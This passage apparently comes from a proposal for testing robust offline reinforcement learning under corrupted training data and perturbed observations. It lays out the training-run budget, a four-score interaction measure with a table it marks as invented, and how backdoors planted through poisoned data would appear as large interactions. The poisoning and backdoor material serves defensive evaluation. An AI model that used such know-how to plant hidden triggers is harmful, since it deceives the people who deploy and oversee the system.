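An adaptive attacker could also tailor the data corruption to the particular defence. The standard adversarial corruption uses a separate EDAC agent, so it may underestimate the damage such an attacker could do. A backdoor needs its own test condition, in which the change at deployment matches the one in the poisoned data.

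With four training runs per version, the basic design requires 480 runs ($2 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 \times 4$). RORL takes about 25 hours per run, so the total is at most roughly 12,000 hours on one graphics card, or ten days on 50 cards. Adding radii or attacks doesn't require more training.

### Reading the four scores

Let $S_{00}$ be the score with clean training and accurate observations, $S_{c0}$ the score with corrupted training only, $S_{0p}$ the score with perturbed observations only, and $S_{cp}$ the score with both. If corruption doesn't change the share of its score that a policy keeps under perturbation, then

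$$S_{cp} = \frac{S_{c0}\,S_{0p}}{S_{00}}.$$

A difference between the measured score and this prediction is an interaction. The scores below are invented to show how this works.

| Invented policy | $S_{00}$ | $S_{c0}$ | $S_{0p}$ | $S_{cp}$ | Predicted $S_{cp}$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 72 | 48 | 48 | Corruption doesn't change the share kept |
| B | 90 | 60 | 72 | 30 | 48 | Corruption makes the policy more fragile |
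| C | 90 | 60 | 72 | 57 | 48 | Corruption makes the policy steadier |
| D | 90 | 5 | 72 | 4 | 4 | The policy learned too little to tell |

Policy D matches the prediction perfectly, but only because its performance was already so low that it had almost no room to fall further. RORL has the same problem in the existing combined test.

Under perturbation, policy A keeps 80% of its score after both clean and corrupted training, but it loses 18 points after clean training and only 12 after corrupted training. Comparing only the points lost would therefore suggest that corruption made the policy steadier. A paper should report all four scores so that readers can check both measures.

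A backdoor would show up as a very large interaction between corrupted training data and perturbed observations. If the trigger did no harm to clean-trained agents, the average losses that Gong and colleagues report would correspond to scores of roughly 100 for clean-trained agents with or without the trigger, 97 for poisoned agents without it, and 41 for poisoned agents with it. With no interaction, the predicted score for poisoned agents with the trigger would be 97.

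Small interactions are hard to detect. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10, the average of four runs has a standard error of 5. If the averages are independent, the gap between the measured and predicted scores for policies like these has a standard error of about 8, so even the 18-point gap for policy B would be only just convincing. More training runs would reduce this noise, as would testing each trained policy with and without perturbation and comparing the share of its score that it keeps.

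The same scores show whether a defence carries over. If smoothing raises $S_{c0}$, it helps against corrupted data even with accurate observations. If the Huber loss raises $S_{0p}/S_{00}$, it helps against perturbed observations even after clean training.

To test whether the defences conflict, one would compare all four versions of a method under both threats. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the method scores 30 with neither defence, 36 with smoothing alone, and 50 with the Huber loss alone. If each defence multiplies the score by the same factor with or without the other, the version with both should score 60. If it scored 45 instead, adding smoothing would have undone part of the Huber loss's benefit.
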